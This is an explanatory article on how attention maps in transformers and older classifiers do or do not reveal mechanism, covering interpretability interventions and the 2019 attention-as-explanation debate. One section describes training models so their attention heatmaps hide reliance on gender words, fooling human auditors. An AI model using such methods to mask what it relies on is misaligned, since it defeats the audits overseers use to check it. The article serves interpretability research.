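# How attention moves across the layers of a language model, and what attention maps show about mechanism

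## What an attention map records

A transformer language model is a neural network that reads text and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Attention is the part of the network that moves information between tokens. At every layer, it computes a set of weights for each token, which determine how much information that token takes from itself and from each token before it. An attention map is a table of these weights, usually plotted as a heatmap. In many such plots, the weight is spread across the whole input in the early layers, and some layers later it is concentrated on the word the answer depends on, which looks a lot like a search. Some researchers have cited this pattern as evidence of how a model reaches its answers, but others doubt that it shows much.

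### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most later language models keep only the half of that design that generates text. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands long in large ones. A stack of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer has several attention heads, which run in parallel, and a feed-forward network (MLP), which processes each position separately.

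*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) describes the model in terms of a residual stream, a running vector at each token position. Each attention head and each MLP reads from that vector and adds its output back, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original token's embedding and everything earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the last position into probabilities for the next token.

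Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions, so if the last position holds something about an earlier word, some head moved it there. This also makes attention maps harder to read than they look, because a column's label names only the original word. By the middle layers, the vector at "Paris" also contains whatever heads have copied from earlier words, but the heatmap still labels that column "Paris".

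A head lets each token give weight only to itself and to earlier tokens, because otherwise the model would see the token it is supposed to predict during training. The model enforces this with a mask, which sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the weights are computed. The upper triangle of the map is therefore empty, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates. The mask also makes the order of a prompt matter. When a question follows a document, the question's tokens can draw on the document, but the model processes the document's tokens without access to the question.

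### One query, worked through

Each head has three learned matrices that turn the vector at every position into three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key is a score for how well the two match. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, and with d for the length of a key, the head computes

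softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results in its row, so the weights are positive and sum to 1.

Suppose a head with d = 64, the size Vaswani and colleagues used, processes the four tokens "Mary waved and then", and the query at "then" has dot products of 24, 8, 0 and 0 with the four keys. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their exponentials are about 20.1, 2.7, 1 and 1, which sum to 24.8, so the attention weights are about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds the results. The value vectors below are invented and have only two numbers each, to keep the arithmetic short.

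| Token | Score | Attention weight | Value vector | Weight × value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary | 3 | 0.81 | (1, 0) | (0.81, 0) |
| waved | 1 | 0.11 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.22) |
| and | 0 | 0.04 | (4, 4) | (0.16, 0.16) |
| then | 0 | 0.04 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Sum | | 1.00 | | (0.97, 0.38) |

Without the division by √d, "Mary" would have received more than 99.9999% of the weight. Dot products grow with the number of dimensions in the vectors, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push softmax into a range where its gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

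The weights are also relative. If the score of "waved" rose from 1 to 3, the weight on "Mary" would fall from 0.81 to about 0.48, even though the score of "Mary" had not changed. Attention to a word can drop simply because another word has become a better match.

The last column shows how much each token contributes to the rest of the model, and this order differs from the order of the weights. "Waved" has more than twice the weight of "and", so it would look stronger in a heatmap, but "and" has a longer value vector and contributes slightly more to the output (a length of 0.23 against 0.22).

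### Where a head looks and what it moves

Elhage and colleagues treat the two parts of the formula as separate circuits. Queries and keys form the QK circuit, which determines where the head attends. Values and an output matrix form the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The output matrix maps the result back to the full width of the residual stream. An attention map records only the output of the QK circuit, so it doesn't show what the head copies.

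Elhage and colleagues found an error in very small, single-layer models that an attention map does not reveal. One head learned to raise the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at". In both cases, the head attends from the preposition back to "keep". But what it writes depends only on the word it attends to, so it also raises the probability of "bay" after "keep … in" and of "mind" after "keep … at". The attention looks sensible on a map because the error is in the OV circuit, which determines what the head writes.

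An attention map also doesn't show why a head attended to a particular token. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An earlier method held the attention weights fixed and traced what flowed through them. Its explanation was essentially that the model produced "Sally" because it attended to "Sally". Kamath and colleagues judged that explanation useless because it left out why the head attended to that token and no other.

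Sometimes a head attends to a word because of information that an earlier head copied there from another word. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in the same model that attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had copied information about Zambia from the name of a Zambian charity to that "a". The later head tends to attend from a country to something that does not belong with it. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. Nobody could have worked out the reason for the attention from one head's map.

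### Measuring attention layer by layer

GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that is tiny by current standards, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. A 1,000-token prompt produces about half a million weights per head, or 72 million in all. That is too many to read as heatmaps, so most studies reduce them to a few summary numbers.

Attention mass is the sum of the weights that go to a chosen group of tokens. In the example above, the mass on the two words "Mary waved" is 0.92. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) uses the measure in a typical way. For questions that contain a false claim, the study adds up the weights from the prompt's last token to the words of the claim, at each layer and head. In all ten models tested, the average mass was higher on questions answered wrongly. But a long claim can collect more mass than a short one just by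 having more tokens, and the study went on to fit a regression that includes the claim's length.

A depth profile plots such a measure against the layer number. In an early example, *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, Vig and Belinkov (2019) measured how much of each head's attention in GPT-2 small went to each part of speech. The five heads most drawn to determiners such as "the" were all in the first four layers, and the five most drawn to proper nouns were all in the last three. They left out attention to the first token of each sentence, which took 57% of the total for reasons that seemed to have little to do with the token's meaning. More recently, in *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026) split the prompt into instructions, table and question, and computed each part's share of the attention at every layer.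 They averaged the shares over the tokens of the model's answer and over heads, which can hide what any one head does.

Mass requires the researcher to choose the tokens in advance. Attention entropy does not. It measures how widely a token spreads its weights:

H = −Σⱼ aⱼ log aⱼ

where aⱼ is the weight on token j. Entropy is zero when one token has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, log N, when N tokens share the weight equally. For the weights 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04 it is 0.67 with natural logarithms, against a maximum of 1.39. That maximum grows with the length of the text, so raw values from a short and a long prompt are not comparable. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) divides by log N to correct for this.

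Low entropy means only that attention is concentrated. Swapping the weights of "Mary" and "and" in the example leaves the entropy at 0.67, although the head now attends mostly to a conjunction. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) gives the same warning and adds that lower entropy does not imply better performance.

In some of the models in that study, entropy fell with depth on a few selected tasks. But *Sparse Growing Transformer* (2026), which plots entropy for three open models on 11 tasks, shows it falling sharply in the early layers, rising and falling in the middle, then rising again before a final decline. Whether attention narrows with depth therefore needs to be checked for a given model and task, and the answer may depend on which layers the plot includes.

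### What a mechanistic account claims

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes internally. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) defines the field's aim as finding the components whose activations (the values they compute on a given input) are causally responsible for a behaviour. A full account of a behaviour in a language model has to name the components involved and state what each one reads, from which position, and what it writes.

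In Kamath and colleagues' account of "Aunt Sally", certain heads early in the model attend from "Sally" to the title before it and write onto "Sally" the information that this is an aunt's name. Later, other heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally" because they match against names, and specifically against names of aunts and uncles. Their OV circuits then copy the name to the position where the model needs it. This account is specific enough to test. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" information at "Sally", only where the QK circuits of the later heads read it, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and gave generic aunt names instead.

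Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, make falsifiability part of their definition of the field. They also distinguish explanations that only predict a model's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps, and only the second kind meets their standard for a mechanistic explanation. Different procedures can produce identical outputs, so agreement on outputs is weak evidence about the steps in between.

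An attention map records one of those steps exactly, since its weights are the numbers the model used, but it cannot establish that the answer depended on them. The head may have copied information that no later component used, or several other heads may have supplied the same information. Testing for dependence requires an intervention, which means changing something inside the model, running it, and comparing the outputs.

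### Three kinds of intervention

Ablation switches a component off by replacing its output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron that detects the combination then raises the score of "Prize". If the head is ablated, the neuron receives only "Peace" and no longer raises that score.

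A small drop in performance after ablating a head is poor evidence that the head does little, because a backup head sometimes takes over part of an important head's work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite one measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the ablated head's normal effect, so ablation would have shown only about 30% of it.

Attention knockout is more selective because it leaves the heads running and only stops chosen positions from attending to certain others. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) do this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by setting the relevant scores to minus infinity, as the mask does for later tokens, in every head across a window of neighbouring layers. With the prompt "Beats Music is owned by", one can stop the last token from attending to "Beats Music" in some layers and measure how far the probability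 of "Apple" falls.

In the four-token example, blocking "Mary" changes the weights to 0, 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. Softmax redistributes the blocked weight among the remaining tokens, so the head produces an output it would not normally produce. Some of the damage after a knockout may come from this change in output, which is why *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) includes control runs that block other connections in the same layers. A knockout that has no effect is also ambiguous, because the information may have travelled through a third token or in layers outside the window.

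Activation patching replaces an internal value from one run with its value from another. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt and overwrites the output of one component with the saved version. If the prediction moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component carries information about which landmark the sentence is about. Ablating the component might also damage the model's handling of English, or of sentences about places, and the experimenter could not tell this damage from the loss of landmark information. Patching leaves that other processing alone because the two prompts differ only in the landmark.

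Patching a value from the wrong prompt into the right run tests whether the component is necessary for the answer, while patching a value from the right prompt into the wrong run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the answer. In the Nobel circuit, with random words as the wrong prompt, the head is necessary but not sufficient, because restoring "Nobel" doesn't help while "Peace" is still missing. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that changing how success is measured or how the prompt is corrupted could also lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

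The claim that attention works like a search raises two questions we can test with these tools. The first is whether attention narrows onto the needed item over successive layers, which a depth profile can show if it tracks attention to that item as well as entropy. The second is whether the narrowing produces the answer. To test this, we have to block or replace attention in the layers where it narrows and check whether the model still answers correctly.

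## Film reviews: the 2019 dispute over whether attention weights explain a prediction

Researchers first added attention to recurrent networks, before the transformer existed. By the late 2010s, many text classifiers had a single attention layer, and people presented its weights as the reason for a prediction. If such a model classed a film review as negative and its heatmap was darkest over "waste", people naturally concluded that this word had decided the classification. In 2019, several groups tested this interpretation on similar models. They agreed about more of the results than their papers' titles suggest.

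### One attention layer on a recurrent network

The typical model in the dispute takes a whole review and outputs the probability that it is positive. It turns each word into a vector, from which an encoder produces a new vector for that word, called its hidden state. The encoder was usually a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text one word at a time in both directions, keeping a memory of the words it has already processed. The attention layer scores each hidden state against a learned vector, turns the scores into weights with softmax, multiplies each hidden state by its weight, and adds up the results. A final layer converts the sum into a probability.

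Attention seems easier to use as an explanation here than in a transformer, because each review has only one set of weights, with no heads or layers to choose among, and everything the final layer receives has passed through those weights. But the hidden states are already mixed, like the vectors in a transformer's middle layers. The BiLSTM processes the whole review before the attention layer runs, so the hidden state at "was" may contain the verdict expressed by "waste" a few words away.

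### Correlations, shuffled weights and adversarial weights

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of how much each word matters, and a different set of weights should give a different prediction. Their datasets included film reviews from IMDB (179 words on average), single sentences from film reviews (the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, or SST), news articles, and hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. They also tested question answering and inference between sentences.

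To check the agreement, they computed two other importance scores for each word. The gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in the word, with the attention weights held fixed. The leave-one-out score is the change in the output after deleting the word. They compared the resulting rankings with the ranking by attention using Kendall's τ:

τ = (pairs of words in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

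It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table gives averages, with a range where they differ between the two predicted classes.

| Dataset | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, no context |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IMDB reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| SST sentences | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
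| Hockey or baseball posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in discharge summaries | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Type of anaemia in discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.37 means the two rankings agree on about 68% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement is much better in the last column, which comes from a simpler encoder that processes each word separately. Jain and Wallace suspected the BiLSTM was the problem, because it computes attention over hidden states that combine information from multiple words, while the heatmap assigns each weight to a single word.

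Jain and Wallace acknowledged that long reviews contain many words that hardly matter, and that the more or less arbitrary ranking of these words lowers τ. But the same noise affects gradients and leave-one-out scores, and the average τ between those two was still more than 0.2 higher than between attention and either one.

Jain and Wallace next kept each text's hidden states fixed, randomly reassigned the attention weights among its words 100 times, and took the median change in the output. In many texts the change was tiny, even where one word had originally received a large share of the attention.

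The third experiment was a deliberate search for misleading weights. For each text, Jain and Wallace looked for weights as different as possible from the originals that kept the output within 0.01 of its old value (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between two sets of weights a and b by the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

JSD(a, b) = ½ KL(a‖m) + ½ KL(b‖m)

where m is the average of a and b, and KL(a‖m) = Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ/mⱼ). It is 0 when the weights are identical and log 2, about 0.69, when they have no word in common. In many texts the search got close to that maximum. One review had received a positive probability of 0.01, with attention concentrated on "waste". The search moved the attention to "was", and the output was still 0.01. Jain and Wallace argued that "waste" and "was" cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

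The diabetes task was an exception. When the model had predicted that a patient was diabetic, shuffling the weights changed the output a lot, and adversarial weights were hard to find. Jain and Wallace think this is because a few words in those summaries are strong evidence of diabetes, so the predicted probability drops when the model stops attending to them.

### Removing the attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, applied a lower standard. They tested only whether the weights rank the hidden states correctly by their effect on the decision, and ignored what the encoder had done to the words. Their models sorted documents into five or ten classes, such as the topics of questions on Yahoo Answers or the star ratings of film reviews. In the main design, the final attention layer assigns a weight to each sentence of a document. To remove a sentence, they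 set its weight to zero, rescaled the other weights to sum to 1 and reran the final layer.

Removing the sentence with the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more than removing a random one, and where it did not, the two sentences tended to have similar weights. So the weights carry some information about importance. But in 84% to 90% of documents, depending on the dataset, neither removal changed the predicted class, although most documents had no more than about ten sentences. This is probably partly because documents repeat information. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

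Serrano and Smith therefore removed items one at a time, starting with the highest attention weight, and counted how many removals it took to flip the decision. They compared this with removing items in order of the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight. If another order flips the decision with fewer removals, the most important items are not first in the attention order. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. In models that attended directly to hundreds of words, flipping the decision often required removing a large fraction of them, far more than the few that stand out on a heatmap.

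They also varied the encoder. Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder could mix each word only with its close neighbours than when it was recurrent, and sooner still with no encoder. In the models without an encoder, attention ranked the items about as well as gradients did, or better. This matches the last column of Jain and Wallace's correlations. The most consistent finding of the dispute is that attention weights are a fair guide to the input words if no encoder has mixed the words first.

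Later accounts sometimes make Serrano and Smith's result more dramatic. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, write that removing low-attention tokens sometimes caused catastrophic failures. Serrano and Smith conclude only that attention noisily predicts importance and is not a fail-safe indicator of it.

### "Attention is not not Explanation"

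Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the adversarial weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the model that computes them and searched for new ones separately for each review. The new weights did not come from a trained model, and perhaps no trained model would produce them.

The search also had a great deal of freedom, as a little algebra shows. Write hⱼ for the hidden state of word j and θ for the weights of the final layer. The output depends on

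θ · Σⱼ aⱼhⱼ = Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ, with sⱼ = θ · hⱼ

so each word has a score sⱼ, and the prediction depends only on the weighted average of the scores. An average IMDB review has 179 weights. Keeping the prediction fixed imposes one equation on them, and summing to 1 imposes another, which leaves 177 directions in which the weights can move. A probability of 0.01 corresponds to an average score of about −4.6. If the BiLSTM has spread the negative verdict so that "was" also scores −4.6, the model can put all its attention on "was" without any change in the output.

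Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded from this that "existence does not entail exclusivity". Other weights might have led to the same prediction, but the model computed these, and they can be an explanation without being the only one. Jain and Wallace had already noted that several explanations might be valid at once, but they thought a heatmap should then show all of them.

In a talk on the paper, Wiegreffe and Pinter set three conditions for calling attention a faithful explanation: attention should be necessary to the model, it should be hard to manipulate, and the weights should still be useful outside the model that learned them. Their experiments test these conditions.

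To test whether the models needed attention, they froze the attention weights at equal values and retrained the models. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases found and has a maximum of 1. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one of the two news tasks. They dropped both news datasets because, they wrote, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". If a model would do as well without learned attention weights, its insensitivity to shuffling them is little evidence about whether attention can explain predictions.

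They then trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much the attention weights vary from that alone. On SST, the weights stayed similar. On the diabetes dataset, the weights for negative cases already differed widely between runs, which makes the adversarial weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

For the third condition, they built a diagnostic network that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights fixed in advance. If the BiLSTM's weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table gives the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

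| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the diagnostic network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The BiLSTM's weights beat both equal weights and weights the network learned itself, though only narrowly on SST. They evidently mark words that matter for the task. This does not show that the BiLSTM's own prediction depended on those words, since a weight can fall on a relevant word even when the hidden states at other positions carry the evidence.

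Wiegreffe and Pinter responded to the per-review search with the adversarial models in the last row. They trained complete models to match the original model's predictions while moving their attention away from the original's, with a setting that controls how much each goal counts. The attention could move, but less freely than in the per-review search. On IMDB, one adversarial model kept an F1 of 0.906 with an average divergence of 0.405, well short of the 0.69 maximum. Pushing the attention further away changed the predictions much more than the per-review search had suggested. On SST, though, the attention could move almost freely.

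Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, doubted that this experiment could show much. An adversarial model trained to copy the original's predictions must also copy its mistakes, which pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and probably towards similar attention. Even a large divergence would not show whether the new weights are misleading or just another reasonable explanation. They also proposed a change to the model. In their view, ordinary training does not push the BiLSTM to keep information about each word in that word's hidden state, so they added training objectives that do, for example by penalising the distance between the hidden state and the word's embedding. They report that this makes attention a more credible explanation.

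Wiegreffe and Pinter rejected the general conclusion that attention cannot explain a prediction, but they did not declare attention faithful. They confirmed that adversarial weights exist for some tasks, and they advised caution to anyone looking for a single true account of a prediction in a heatmap.

### Models trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) asked in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* whether someone could deliberately train a model to produce a misleading heatmap. This mattered in practice because other researchers had used attention to words such as "she" to check classifiers for gender bias.

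They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = −λ log(1 − attention mass on the forbidden words)

where λ sets its strength. With no attention on the forbidden words the penalty is zero. At a mass of 0.5 it is 0.69λ, and it grows without limit as the mass approaches 1.

One task was to distinguish surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data where gender was a useful clue. A BiLSTM reached 96.4% accuracy with 50.3% of its attention on gender words. After training with the penalty, it reached 96.7% with less than 0.01% of its attention on those words. A model trained without gender words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised model was almost certainly still using them.

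Pruthi and colleagues traced how this was possible on a related task, predicting gender from biographies. When they set the attention on the pronouns to exactly zero after training, the BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because it had copied the pronouns' information into the hidden states of neighbouring words. A model with no encoder cannot do that, and its accuracy fell to about 50%. It had instead got around the training penalty by making the forbidden words' vectors longer, which offset their small weights.

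They then showed heatmaps from the occupation models to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw ordinary attention, and none when they saw manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated heatmaps nearly as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00). A heatmap is therefore poor evidence in an audit if the developer has a reason to hide something, though this result does not show that ordinary training produces misleading maps.

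### Faithful or plausible

The students found the manipulated heatmaps convincing, although the heatmaps were wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. They warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and trusts the accompanying explanation.

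Human approval of an explanation cannot establish that it is faithful to the model, and neither can better results by the people who use it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking heatmaps and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected what the model had done.

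Jacovi and Goldberg also describe what each test of faithfulness assumes. Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights count against attention only if similar decisions on similar inputs must come from similar reasoning. Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models rest on the doubtful assumption that two models with the same predictions reason in the same way. Removing words, as Serrano and Smith removed hidden states, assumes that inputs contribute independently, which is false when two sentences carry the same evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation method to fail somewhere under such strict tests, so they would rather know how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

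Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, thought the dispute had overlooked a simpler option, saliency methods. These are designed to measure which input words mattered for a prediction, which is what most people who plotted attention wanted to know. One method multiplies the gradient for each word by the word's vector, and another blanks out the word and measures the change in the output. Saliency methods follow the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe one step, after the encoder has mixed the words. Critics had already used gradients as the standard for judging attention, so Bastings and Filippova asked why researchers didn't use the gradients directly.

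Bastings and Filippova list problems with saliency too. Blanking out a word gives the model an input unlike anything in its training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. A list of word scores also cannot describe how a deep network combined the words. They still considered it worthwhile to study what attention does inside a model, which is closer to the subject of the other cases here.

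### What carries over to transformers

The mixing problem is worse in transformers, which mix the words again at every layer, whereas a BiLSTM classifier mixes them once, before attention. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) compared attention weights with the structure that transformers had learned. The weights recovered that structure fairly well in one-layer models but revealed little about it in deep ones.

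Pruthi and colleagues showed that attention can also be manipulated in BERT, a transformer with 12 layers of 12 heads. They attached a neutral Wikipedia sentence to each film review and penalised attention from BERT's classification token to the review. The largest attention mass that any head gave to the review fell from 96.2% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%. Accuracy without the review was about 50%.

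Softmax attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap of them cannot distinguish a word that supports the prediction from one that counts against it. In a negative review that mentions "good service", both the praise and the complaints can get high weights. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) removed the input with the highest weight and checked whether the model became less confident. It became more confident in 31% of cases on Yelp reviews and 40% on questions about images, where the models tested included two transformers. Multiplying each weight by its gradient, which can be negative, cut these rates to 2% and 6%.

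The argument from adversarial weights applies less directly to transformers. It relied on a model with one set of attention weights, directly before the output, that could be replaced while everything else stayed fixed. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and changing the attention weights in an early layer changes the queries, keys and values in all later ones. A search for alternative weights would have to account for these effects across the whole network. The broader lesson still applies, because a transformer can also reach the same output in several ways, for instance when a backup head takes over from an ablated one.

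The result from Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights baseline transfers least well to transformers. Their news classifiers did not need learned attention because the BiLSTM had already moved information between words. In a transformer, only attention does that, though a single head or its particular pattern may still not be needed. Even among recurrent models, attention matters more when the output is a sequence. In Pruthi and colleagues' translation model, equal weights lowered the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, from 24.4 to 18.5.

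Decision flips are also a poor measure for a language model, as Serrano and Smith pointed out. With tens of thousands of possible next tokens, almost any disturbance can change the top one. Activation patching between two matched prompts avoids this by measuring how far the model's output shifts from one specific answer towards another.

### Tests from 2026

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, made such a comparison in a transformer trained on number theory. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + ax + b. Its rank is 0 if it has only finitely many rational solutions, and 1 if, roughly speaking, a single solution generates infinitely many. For each prime p, aₚ is p + 1 minus the number of points on the curve in arithmetic modulo p. Konda trained a two-layer transformer to tell rank 0 from rank 1 using rescaled values of a₁ to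 a₁₂₈, and it was right about 99% of the time.

Konda trained 50 such models, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the others. At this coarse level, the attention made sense, because the values at the primes determine all the rest. To find out which primes mattered most, Konda took pairs of curves, one of each rank, and replaced the residual stream at one position in the rank-1 run with its value from the rank-0 run. An effect of 1 means that the output moved all the way to the rank-0 result. The effects are averages over 200 pairs for one of the models, shown next to the attention weights of one first-layer head.

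| Input | Patching effect | Attention weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a₃₁ | 0.034 | below 0.01 |
| a₁₃ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| a₁₉ | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| a₇ | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| a₁₁ | below 0.01 | 0.101 |

This head gave almost no attention to the input with the largest effect, and the input it attended to most was not among the ten with the largest effects. Konda concluded that attention correctly shows that primes matter but not which ones.

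The exact order of the primes is somewhat uncertain, because all the effects are small and another of Konda's results is evidence against it. Three of the five neurons that best separate the ranks weight each prime almost exactly in proportion to log p / p, as a known formula for estimating the rank does. That gives a₁₁ about twice the weight of a₃₁, which fits the attention results better than the patching results. The neuron weights and the patching results may be compatible, since a patching effect also depends on how much the two curves differ at that prime.

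Other small transformers have passed the same kind of test. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies models that predict closing brackets, a task that depends on the most recent bracket still open. One layer puts over 98% of its attention on that bracket, compared with less than 2% if attention were spread equally. Blocking that connection lowers accuracy on long-distance cases from above 99% to below 5%. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) compares whole layers in 31 models, each with one layer of concentrated attention and one of diffuse attention. Patching the output of the concentrated layer transfers much of the information that distinguishes two inputs, while patching the diffuse layer transfers almost none. Patching both does no better than patching the concentrated layer alone.

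The task may account for much of the difference. The bracket models depend on one particular token that no other can replace. Evidence about the rank of a curve is spread over dozens of primes, so no single prime matters much, and the order of their attention weights is a weak guide to which ones matter most. Film reviews are more like the curves, since a reviewer who hated a film usually says so more than once.

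## Separator and first tokens: high attention with little effect

Many transformer heads put most of their attention on a token that has no bearing on the task, such as a separator between two paragraphs, a comma, or the first token. A head concentrated on such a token can have the same low entropy as a head concentrated on the answer, so it can easily be mistaken for a sign that the model has found the answer. The best-known early study of this was on BERT.

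### The separator token in BERT

BERT has no mask over later tokens, so each token can attend to the whole input. The input starts with a classification token and has a separator token after each text. In *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019), Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, each with two paragraphs and at most 128 tokens. In layers 6 to 10, over half of all attention went to the two separators. Attention spread equally over 128 tokens would have given them about 1/64. Many heads attended instead to the classification token in the early layers and to periods and commas in the last layers.

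Clark and colleagues suggested that a head attends to the separator when the head's function doesn't apply to the current word. For example, one head in layer 8 attends from direct objects to their verbs, and picks the right verb 87% of the time. In the same head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to the separator. Attention from the separators is evidence against another explanation, that heads gather a summary of each paragraph there for later heads to read. If they did, this attention should spread over the paragraph, but more than 90% of it went to the separators themselves.

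To test this, Clark and colleagues computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onwards, where attention to the separator becomes high, the gradients for that attention are very small. They concluded that heads use the separator as a "no-op", a programming term for an instruction that does nothing.

This test changes one weight and holds the others fixed, but in a running model, any attention taken from the separator would go to other tokens. The small gradients show that adding more of the separator's vector makes little difference, not that BERT could work without the separator.

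### Weighting attention by the size of the value

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, explained how such large weights can have so little effect. Write xⱼ for the vector at position j and aᵢⱼ for the weight that position i gives it. The head's output at position i is

yᵢ = (Σⱼ aᵢⱼ v(xⱼ)) W_O, with v(x) = xW_V + b_V

Matrix multiplication is linear, so the output matrix W_O can move inside the sum:

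yᵢ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

The output is a sum with one term per token. The length of each term, aᵢⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖, is that token's value-weighted contribution, but an attention map shows only the attention weight aᵢⱼ.

Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.8 to a separator whose transformed vector f(x) has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.2 to a noun whose transformed vector has length 4. The separator contributes 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the noun contributes 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. A heatmap would show the separator with four times the noun's weight, but the separator contributes a tenth as much to the head's output.

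Kobayashi and colleagues found this pattern in BERT. Separators, classification tokens and punctuation stood out in their plot of attention weights by layer, as in Clark and colleagues' results, but added little in their plot of contributions. For separators, weight and vector length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so heads that attended to them more tended to take shorter vectors from them. The correlation was −0.34 for classification tokens, −0.25 for periods and commas, and close to zero for everything else.

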